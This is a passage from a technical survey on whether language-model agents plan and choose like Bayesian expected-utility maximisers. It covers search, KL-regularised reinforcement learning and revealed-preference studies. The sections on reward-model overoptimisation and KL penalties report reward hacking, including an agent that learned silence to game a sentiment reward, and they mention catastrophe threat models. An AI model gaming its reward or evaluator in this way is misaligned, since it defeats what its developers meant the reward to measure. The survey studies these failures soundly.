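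A second experiment, on noughts and crosses, gave mixed support to the theory. A model with 2.7 million parameters learned from all 255,168 possible games and then played as if it were going to win. Two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first against a random opponent, with a draw counting as half a win. Its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The rise doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence disappears in the limit.

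### Base models and reinforcement learning

A base model has never been trained on the consequences of its own actions, so we should expect both faults when developers use it as an agent. Further training on expert demonstrations won't remove self-delusion if the experts had information that the model lacks. Reinforcement learning is closer to what the proofs require, because the model acts and receives a response, and training makes successful actions more likely. The benefit should be limited to the kinds of situation that occur in training, and it depends on the quality of the feedback. If the grader can't tell that Maxwell didn't write the paper, training won't discourage the model from guessing.

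In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found behaviour much like that of the conditioning model on the slot machines. They gave Gemma 2 models, released in 2024, a history of button presses and rewards and varied how often the last press was repeated. Their standard prompt asked for brief reasoning. The model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, even when its rewards were low. The model with 27 billion parameters did so only 14 per cent of the time, though it tended to stick with the best button it had already tried. Reinforcement learning on the small model's own reasoning and play cut how often it chose the most frequent button from 70 to 35 per cent for histories with up to ten repetitions, but the rate stayed high for histories with more. This may be copying rather than self-delusion, since repetition is common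 in text and a model can learn to continue it without inferring anything about a hidden expert.

Reinforcement learning can also make exploration worse. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that models with 3 and 7 billion parameters trained this way lost less reward overall on similar tasks, but stopped trying the best option too early more often than the original model. This training reinforces actions that succeed, so it can't reinforce an option the model no longer tries.

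A cleaner test of self-delusion is to show a model only its own answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then offered them advice and a chance to change their answer. Gemma 3 12B, answering without reasoning, changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when there was no advice. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence, although the answer contained no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview had the same bias. OpenAI trained o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, so such training doesn't always remove the effect.

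A model's past mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on keeping a running total by looking up one number per turn and adding it. The researchers inserted errors into the models' earlier answers, and the more they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This happened even to Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, all answering without reasoning, although they were nearly perfect after an error-free history. In human text, a page of wrong sums is good evidence of a careless author, so a good predictor should expect more wrong sums, but it makes a mistake if it uses that expectation to choose its own next answer.

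Qwen3 models trained to reason by reinforcement learning did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations, or the models may have worked out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. Asking other models to reason step by step did not fix the problem, which favours the first explanation, but deleting the earlier turns helped, which favours the second.

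### False first steps

In some cases a model's own text may improve its behaviour. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, start from the finding that models' activations predict their next few words much better than their later ones, as if they planned only a short way ahead. Their explanation treats a whole response *s* as a hypothesis and the prompt *I* as evidence:

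$$P(s \mid I) \propto P(I \mid s)\,P(s)$$

They suggest that human-written prompts are slightly unfamiliar to a model, which means that many responses fit the prompt about equally well and the prior *P*(*s*) largely determines the first steps. As the model writes, the context fills with the kind of text most familiar to it. The evidence then outweighs the prior, and the plan shifts and settles.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which generated lists of numbers without reasoning. When each model guessed people's heights one after another, its activations predicted later guesses better as the list grew. A simpler explanation could be that the models always chose the most likely token, and lists produced that way often fall into repeating patterns that are easy to predict.

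In the other experiment, the models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the list. With a true mean of 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When the prompt contained 64 of Llama's own numbers, the average was 9.4. Llama's first number also became significantly more accurate for means of 50 and 0, but significantly less accurate for means of 30 and −30, and none of Qwen's changes was statistically significant. The starting bias is reasonably good evidence that a prior influences the first step, at least in Llama. The evidence that a model's own text corrects the bias is weaker, and nobody has shown this effect in ordinary writing. The mechanism differs from both faults described above because it involves neither a hidden fact nor an expectation of poor play later.

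### Conversations with deployed models

In an ordinary chat, the model's earlier replies become part of the prompt for the next one. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model that hides its reasoning, continue 150 real conversations. Another language model judged that earlier replies had spoiled 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 responses. In 27 cases, GPT-5.2 repeated or relied on a false fact from an earlier reply, much as in the Maxwell example. In 39, it followed an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction.

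When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the judge no longer found any faults in the three most common categories. This rules out conversation length as the cause, but the result is partly to be expected, because a response can't repeat a false fact that has been removed. In one case GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as if it had written it. The original replies came from logged chats, so the model was probably treating another model's words as its own in those conversations too.

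*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing a model's earlier replies improves its final answer. Users revealed the details of a task over several turns, and the researchers then replayed each conversation with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged". Across five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores for choosing the right function calls rose by 0.223, but scores for writing code fell by 0.133. On tasks graded pass or fail, 51 per cent of the failures became passes and 15 per cent of the passes became failures. Some of these reversals may be chance, because the models' answers varied between runs even at the most predictable setting.

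Deleting a reply is a cruder remedy than treating it as an intervention, because deletion removes useful content along with the false evidence. A draft program, for example, can help with the next step even if it is not reliable evidence of what the user wanted. When Li and colleagues instead replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly, 32 per cent of the replacements improved the final score, 11 per cent lowered it and 58 per cent made no difference. How close a reply was to the end of the conversation barely predicted whether removing it would help.

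## What do search and reinforcement learning add, and what do they maximise?

The main ways of turning a language model into a planner maximise different things. Search looks for the response with the highest score from an evaluator. Return-conditioned generation imitates whatever people did before they got a high reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trades reward against staying close to the original model. Only the last comes close to AIXI's calculation, and only under certain conditions. All three rely on scores or predictions that contain errors, and stronger optimisation can make those errors matter more.

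### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest search method, best-of-*n*, generates *n* complete responses, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. The scores often come from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Best-of-*n* maximises the score, but only over the *n* responses the model generated.

More samples bring diminishing returns. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of *n* samples averages at most √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the mean (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026). Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises that limit only from 3.0 to 4.3. Best-of-*n* sampling also stays fairly close to the base model. Its KL divergence from that model is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* (*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, 2025), which is 5.9 nats (about 8.5 bits) for 1,000 samples.

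Best-of-n chooses a whole response at once, whereas AIXI leaves its later choices open until it has more information. In the coin example, watching a flip was worth 0.04 because the agent could then buy the ticket only if it landed heads. A search over fixed plans would compare "watch, then buy", which loses 0.1 on average, with "watch, then don't buy", which gains nothing, so it would give the flip no value. A sampled plan can include a condition, such as "buy if it lands heads", but the evaluator has to work out that plan's value.

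### Searching over steps

Tree search scores partial responses as well as finished ones. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses beam search, a form of tree search in which the program keeps several partial solutions, has the model write possible next steps for each, and retains those with the highest scores. The search is greedy if the program keeps only one solution at each step, and it reduces to best-of-n if the program never branches.

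Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, derive what the ideal scores would be for a system that samples its steps. Suppose a verifier gives accurate probabilities that reasoning is correct. The probability of a next step *y*, given that the whole solution is correct, is then proportional to

$$P(y)\,V(y)\,Q(y)$$

where *P* is the base model's probability of writing the step, *V* is the probability that the step is correct, and *Q* is the probability that the base model would finish the solution correctly from there. Sampling every step this way gives the exact posterior over solutions, conditional on correctness.

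A search that takes the step with the highest *Q* is closer to a maximiser, but *Q* is calculated as if the base model will choose every later step. The search can therefore make the same mistake as in the three-card game, where a search guided by random players' results would start with a heart even though it could have found the winning diamonds itself. Monte Carlo tree search gets closer to AIXI's look-ahead by simulating many continuations and updating its estimates from its own choices, which improve as the search runs.

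Fadeeva and colleagues tested several methods on a small model, Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, which wrote out its reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average of five benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sample | 70.6 | 56.0 | 47.9 |
| Majority vote of 25 samples | 76.5 | 63.4 | 56.2 |
| Beam search using *V* | 77.4 | 44.8 | 46.0 |
| Beam search using *Q* | 80.1 | 64.8 | 58.7 |
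| Sampling using *V* and *Q*, then a majority vote | 81.1 | 70.3 | 63.1 |

Beam search using *V* generated about 34 times as many tokens as a single sample and was less accurate on average, though it improved accuracy on MATH, which resembles the verifier's training data. The best method also departed from an exact posterior, because it raised the verifier's scores to the tenth power and so favoured high scores much more strongly than Bayes' rule would.

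### Asking for a high return

Return-conditioned generation uses no search. Developers train a model on records of actions labelled with their return, the total reward that followed. They then put a high return in the prompt and have the model predict the actions. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes this as reducing reinforcement learning to a prediction problem.

Suppose half the people in the records chose option A, which always pays 1, and half chose option B, which pays 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. If we tell the model that the return was 10, it should predict B with certainty:

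$$P(B \mid \text{return}=10) = \frac{0.5\times 0.01}{0.5\times 0.01 + 0.5\times 0} = 1$$

But B has an expected value of only 0.1, a tenth of A's. The prediction is right, since everyone who received 10 had chosen B, but choosing B will usually produce nothing. The model's error is to treat luck as a result of the choice, and unlike self-delusion, this error involves no hidden facts. AIXI would choose A, because it would average over each option's outcomes before comparing the options.

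Asking for a return of 1 would have selected A, so the developer needs to know which return to ask for, and working that out is a large part of planning. Where chance plays no role, the highest return in the records is a safe target because the same actions will produce it again. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) notes that the method became popular mainly for such environments, with records from near-experts. To choose better targets, *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) estimates the best return the data support in each state, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

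Best-of-n has the same weakness if it scores plans by a single simulated outcome. If each option is simulated 100 times, there is a 63 per cent chance that B pays 10 at least once and is chosen.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. If it maximised reward alone, the ideal result would be a model that always gives the single highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward. Developers often prevent it by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the base model *π*₀. For responses *y* with reward *r*(*y*), the objective is

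$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence from the trained model to the base model, multiplied by a constant *β* that sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = *β* log(*π*\*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) + *β* log *Z*. If we substitute this into the objective, the *π*₀ terms cancel and leave

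$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Since *Z* doesn't depend on *π*, the best policy is the one that makes this KL divergence zero, which is *π*\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof.

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) takes the place of the likelihood, and *π*\* is the posterior. Halving *β* has the same effect as seeing the evidence twice. The analogy is exact when the reward is *β* times the log of the probability that a response is correct, because *π*\* is then the posterior given correctness.

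But this update is over possible responses rather than hypotheses about the world. We can describe any reweighting of responses by positive numbers as a Bayesian update, so a model could match *π*\* exactly and still have very inaccurate beliefs. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning turns a language model into a Bayesian agent.

*β* determines how close *π*\* is to a pure maximiser. Suppose one response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the base model gives the rewarded response a probability of 0.001.

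| *β* | Probability of the rewarded response |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% |

The policy comes close to maximising reward once the difference in reward between responses, divided by *β*, is well above the log ratio of their base probabilities. A response that has zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability, however small *β* is.

The Bayesian reading needs care when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose options A and B from before have equal base probabilities, and *β* = 1. If we reweight whole outcomes by exp(*r*), A gets a weight of 2.7 and B gets 0.99 + 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 221, so B has a probability of 99 per cent. The reweighting raises the probability of B's lucky outcome, which no agent can do. Reinforcement learning changes only the probabilities of actions, so it weights each option by the exponential of its expected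 reward. A then has a weight of e¹ and B e<sup>0.1</sup>, which gives A a probability of 71 per cent.

For decisions over several steps, *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) uses a calculation that works backwards from the end. In state *s*, the value *Q* of an action *a* and the value *V* of the state are

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

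The first equation averages over what might happen next, and the second takes a softened maximum over actions. As *β* approaches zero, the softened maximum becomes an ordinary one over all actions that the base model might take, and the equations alternate between max and sum as AIXI's do. AIXI also averages over hypotheses about its environment, so it can plan actions that help it learn. A trained model does this only if training rewarded it for exploring, and training isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum.

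### Why stronger search can make results worse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the "winner's curse" from auctions to best-of-n. An auction winner often overpays, because the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item most. Similarly, the more responses a system compares, the more likely the top-scoring one is to have an inflated score.

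Suppose the evaluator measures quality perfectly, on a scale from 0 to 1 with all values equally likely, except that one response in 1,000 is worthless and gets the top score. The true quality of the selected response then rises and falls with *n*:

| Samples | Chance of selecting a worthless response | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.94 |
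| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.00 |

The evaluator's score keeps rising as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and a broad class of similar methods, the true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction only once. A developer who can measure true quality on a sample of prompts can therefore look for a single best selection strength.

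Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on models from the GPT-3 era. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and they trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised responses against the small models and scored the results with the large one. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true score under best-of-n followed

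$$R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and is back to its starting level at *d* = *a*/*b*, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. They chose this formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

Normally distributed errors unrelated to quality can't explain the decline. If the small model made only such errors, a higher score would still mean higher quality on average, though by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues conclude that other kinds of error must be involved, and one possibility is rare responses that the evaluator wrongly scores highly. In their experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the trade-off, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

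More training data help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and smaller Qwen3 models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best achievable improvement grew roughly in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, and √(log *M*) rises by only 40 per cent over this range. For the smallest model, log *M* fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Both experiments used a model as the judge, so neither measured how far people's own ratings would fall.

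Searching over steps makes scoring errors more likely to do harm, because a low score early on can permanently discard a good solution. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that such search beat repeated sampling on two mathematics benchmarks when there were few samples, but fell behind as the number grew. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) derives a maximum useful width for beam search. This maximum grows exponentially with the square of the ratio between the true advantage of correct paths and the noise in their scores. When the study's 7-billion-parameter models ranked paths by how predictable the text was, the scores were too noisy for any widening to help.

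Errors in a world model have the same effect as errors in an evaluator, which is why plans that looked successful when a language model was prompted to simulate ALFWorld rarely worked in ALFWorld itself.

Some theorists expect the problem to become dangerous in very capable systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which almost any objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results.

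The decline can be avoided at today's levels of search. If a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, for example, a longer search can't select an invalid one. When the evaluator is imperfect, a system can search more cautiously. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n gets worse beyond some number of samples, and proposes a method that penalises responses the base model would rarely write. The method's performance doesn't fall as samples are added, in theory or in the paper's tests on school mathematics problems.

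### Would a KL penalty keep an agent close to human behaviour?

A base model that imitates trusted people should make a good anchor, because a penalty for leaving it seems to rule out things those people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the penalty may fail when the base model is a Bayesian mixture of hypotheses about how people behave. They rely on four premises:

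- In a new situation, a Bayesian imitator can't rule out everything that people would never do, because it lacks the evidence.
- Reinforcement learning can take an action that the imitator considers unlikely and make it common.
- Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, since "search for whatever earns the most reward" is a short program.
- An imitator that prefers short programs gives simple behaviour a relatively high probability.

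The proof takes any hypothesis about how people behave and constructs a second one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and predicts reward-seeking from then on. If describing the event, the reward and the search takes Δ extra bits, the second hypothesis has at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the first's prior weight. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so afterwards the imitator still assigns reward-seeking at least that share of its probability. An agent can therefore switch to reward-seeking with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about Δ bits, however long it continues. This is the same bound on a mixture's loss as in the coin example.

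More training data barely helps. With more data, the agent has to wait for a more complex event, but the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Training keeps the divergence from the people to the imitator small, and the penalty limits the divergence from the agent to the imitator. Neither limits the divergence from the agent to the people. Suppose people never take some action, the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001, and the agent always takes it. The divergence from the agent to the imitator is then only 6.9 nats, but the divergence from the agent to the people is infinite.

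Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive, with a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the sentiment model scored its empty replies as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences, after which the base model assigned a high probability to further silence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, rated the base model's teaching as better in 89 per cent of comparisons. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent was silent only some of the time, but the base model's teaching was still rated better in 85 per cent.

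The experiment supports the claim that a KL limit can fail to prevent a switch to simple behaviour, because the switch adds little KL divergence. It doesn't test the third premise, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, and the experiment involves no unprecedented event. The theorem proves that a harmful policy can satisfy the KL limit, but not that training would find one. It also assumes an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction. A real model might give the harmful behaviour less probability than the ideal imitator would. It might also give it more, since Li and Teng showed that a predictor with nearly perfect average loss can be badly wrong in rare situations.

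Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and asks a person for help when these lowest probabilities sum to less than 1. With high probability, a requirement to stay close to this imitator is at least as strict as a requirement to stay close to the people it imitates. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

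### Planners with a Bayesian structure

Developers can also write the Bayesian part of an agent as an explicit procedure and use language models for the individual steps. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) does this with posterior sampling, an established exploration method. One language model keeps a written summary of the agent's knowledge and uncertainty and updates it after each attempt. Another draws one plausible hypothesis from the summary, and a third acts as if that hypothesis were true.

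This takes much less computation than AIXI's look-ahead because the agent plans for only one hypothesis at a time. It explores because it sometimes draws a hypothesis under which a neglected option looks best, but it never acts solely to gain information. In the coin example, the agent would assume a bias of either 0.8 or 0.2. Under either assumption, it would expect to learn nothing about the bias from another flip, so it would refuse to pay even a small fee to watch one. Before any flip, it would buy the ticket half the time, although buying loses 0.1 on average.

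The results depended on the language model. In a task with five slot machines, a GPT-4o version did slightly better over 100 plays than the standard algorithm, but only when the researchers increased the randomness of the sampled hypotheses. With less randomness, it often chose the machine that had paid out most. In a short version of RiverSwim, where an agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward, GPT-4o failed to keep track of its beliefs. The early reasoning model o1-mini matched the standard algorithm, but its planning failed when the river was longer. On Wordle, the best rival design didn't significantly beat the GPT-4o version, even when the rival used DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

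The procedure can't correct a bad prior. In a customer-service task, GPT-4o sometimes left the true cause of the problem off its initial list, and the agent then had no clear advantage over other designs. The agent did much better when the researchers made sure the list included the true cause.

Information-directed methods address the other weakness by estimating how much the agent would learn from each action. *Information Directed Tree Search* used a language model to make these estimates for programming, formal mathematics and language tasks. The method did better than uniform search but only about as well as ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, so valuing information explicitly hasn't yet shown a clear benefit on these tasks.

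### Stored plans and internal look-ahead

A network can also act well without planning at the time, because training can store the results of earlier planning as habits. Researchers call this amortised planning. For the ticket priced at 0.6, an agent that worked through every possible count of heads and tails would find that it should buy exactly when heads outnumber tails, and could then follow that rule without planning again. If the price rose to 0.7, the stored rule would make it buy too early, at a lead of one head, while an agent that still planned would wait for a lead of two.

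Search and reinforcement learning can work together. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, trains its network to predict the results of tree search, then uses the improved network to guide the next search. A language model trained by reinforcement learning may likewise learn good habits and compare options in its written reasoning. We can't tell how much of each it does from good performance on familiar tasks. Changing the rewards or the rules, like changing the ticket price, is a better test.

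Some evidence suggests that networks look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of the chess program Leela without its usual search. In positions where the network had found a single best line, a readout of its activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Disturbing the activations for the squares of future moves also impaired its choice of the current move unusually badly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhyming words before it began the second line of a couplet. When they suppressed one of those words, the model wrote a line ending in a different rhyme.

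Both networks therefore used information about later steps to choose earlier ones, which a simple table of habits would not do. But the look-ahead covered only a couple of moves or one line of verse. Neither experiment showed a network estimating the value of several futures, weighting those values by probability and choosing the action with the highest expected value, as AIXI does.

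## Do language-model agents choose as expected-utility maximisers would?

Language-model agents choose only roughly as expected-utility maximisers would. The decisions of strong reasoning models mostly fit a simple utility function and follow fairly closely from the probabilities those models state. But changing the prompt can change which utility function fits, and models are worse at gathering evidence than at using it. The clearest cases of acting against available beliefs come from open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. The newest models in these tests date from early 2026, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

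### What would count as evidence

An expected-utility maximiser that has seen evidence *x* takes the action

$$a(x)=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid x)\,u(a,\theta)$$

where *θ* is the unknown state of the world and *u*(*a*, *θ*) is the utility of taking action *a* in that state. An observer sees the action but neither the beliefs nor the utilities. Suppose an agent pays 0.6 for the ticket on the next coin flip. It may think heads has a probability of 0.68 and care only about money, or it may think the probability is 0.5 and enjoy gambling.

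Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that the problem gets worse if utility can also depend on the evidence. We could then give a utility of 1 to whatever the agent did after seeing *x*, and 0 to everything else. Even a vending machine, which has no beliefs, would maximise that function. Yamin and colleagues therefore let utility depend only on the action and the state of the world. They also measure beliefs separately, by asking a model for a probability in one conversation and for a decision in another.

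Once we have measured an agent's beliefs, we can test whether it maximises expected utility. It fails the test if no single utility function fits its choices, or if none fits them together with the measured beliefs. It also fails if it ignores information that is worth more than it costs. In the coin example, watching a flip before deciding was worth 0.04, so an agent that refused to pay 0.01 for it would not be maximising expected utility.

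### Ranking 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 language models rank outcomes consistently. They used short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B".

The answers varied between attempts, so the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability that a model prefers one outcome to another is Φ(*d*/*s*), where *d* is the first outcome's mean minus the second's, *s* is the square root of the sum of their variances, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If two means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the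 outcome with the higher mean 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models gave more decisive answers, and fitted utilities described their preferences better. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a coin flip settled each comparison. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

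The ranking is real, but these tests don't establish the conclusion drawn from it. If a model always preferred the shorter description, its preferences would never form a cycle, and a utility function would fit its answers perfectly. Nobody thinks the models do this, but a model that imitated the answers of one consistent sort of person would also pass, whether or not it used that ranking to choose its actions.

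Larger models may also look more decisive partly because they are less prone to favour "A" or "B" regardless of the options. The researchers asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always replied "A" would look indifferent between all 500 outcomes.

Neither decisiveness nor the absence of cycles involves chance, so a model could rank certain outcomes flawlessly and still misjudge every gamble.

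### Costs implied by medical decisions

A newer test infers preferences from decisions with uncertain outcomes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models descriptions of patients and asked whether each patient had a particular condition. The cases involved heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

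The right choice depends on how bad each possible mistake is. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1, a missed illness a loss of 4 and deferring a loss of 0.5. To minimise expected loss, a doctor should diagnose the illness when its probability is above 0.5, rule it out when the probability is below 0.125, and defer in between. The researchers worked backwards from each model's stated probabilities and decisions to find the losses that best explained the decisions.

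The table shows how often a model's decision was best given its stated probability and each of three sets of costs. For the last column, the researchers put the model's stated probability into the prompt and refitted the costs.

| Model | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs it reported when asked | Costs fitted after repeating its probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
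| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because a model that always deferred would score 100 per cent. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, and a near-zero penalty for deferring explains that behaviour without reference to the probabilities.

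The second column matters for the ranking experiment because it shows that a model's stated preferences can predict its decisions poorly. This doesn't refute the result from Mazeika and colleagues, who asked about outcomes in general rather than the costs of medical errors, but it is a reason not to assume that stated rankings govern actions.

GPT-5's perfect score in the last column is the best match to an expected-utility maximiser in any of these studies, but it came from a different set of penalties for deferring and for a wrong diagnosis. After the prompt repeated a model's own probability, the model deferred less, as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. An ideal agent's preferences should not change when it is told its own probability estimate.

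The same thing happened when the researchers supplied the true probabilities. If a model had fixed preferences, better beliefs should have improved its decisions by a predictable amount, but the predicted and actual improvements correlated at −0.26. The correlation rose to 0.75 once the researchers let the fitted costs change too. So within one kind of prompt, beliefs and preferences describe the decisions quite well, but they don't behave like separate parts that a developer can adjust one at a time.

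Telling a model which costs to use worked better. The fitted costs usually moved towards the stated ones, though they often fell short or overshot, and sometimes moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the stated costs most often.

### Do decisions follow from stated probabilities?

Fitting costs assumes that a model acts on the probabilities it states. Yamin and colleagues tested this assumption in their study of elicited beliefs, using the same models and medical problems. They proved that if a model does act on its stated probability, two conditions must hold, whatever its utilities are.

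The first condition is that the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about the patient that matters for the decision. A model fails this condition if, among patients to whom it gives a 30 per cent chance of illness, those it diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill more often than the others. Its diagnoses then used information that the stated probability left out.

The second condition is that, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model shifts towards actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill.

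These conditions apply to a wide class of agents, including those that choose with some randomness and those that trade utility against a KL penalty for leaving a default policy, as in the reinforcement learning described earlier. Yamin and colleagues also prove the converse. If both conditions hold, some agent in a slightly broader class could have held the stated beliefs and made the same decisions.

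All 16 combinations of model and medical problem failed the first condition, though most of the failures were small. Knowing the model's decision in addition to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 4.9 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15.2 per cent for Llama-4 Scout. The average reductions were 5.1 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 6.2 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and neither was clearly different from zero. The second condition held strictly in nine combinations and weakly in six. It was violated in the remaining one, Llama-4 Scout on the fever cases.

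A model could fail the first condition even if it acts on the same belief it tries to report. If it reported a good internal estimate with some random error, its decisions would contain information missing from the report. Passing both conditions wouldn't prove sincerity, since a model that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough could also pass.

### The belief–action gap in games

Some researchers decode a model's beliefs from its activations instead of using the probabilities it states. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this for Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In their simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B each round. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from past rounds. The prompt lists all the payoffs, and the model must answer with a single letter.

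Suppose A pays 6 if the opponent plays A and 1 if not, while B always pays 3. A player who thinks the opponent plays A 70 per cent of the time should choose A, which has an expected payoff of 4.5.

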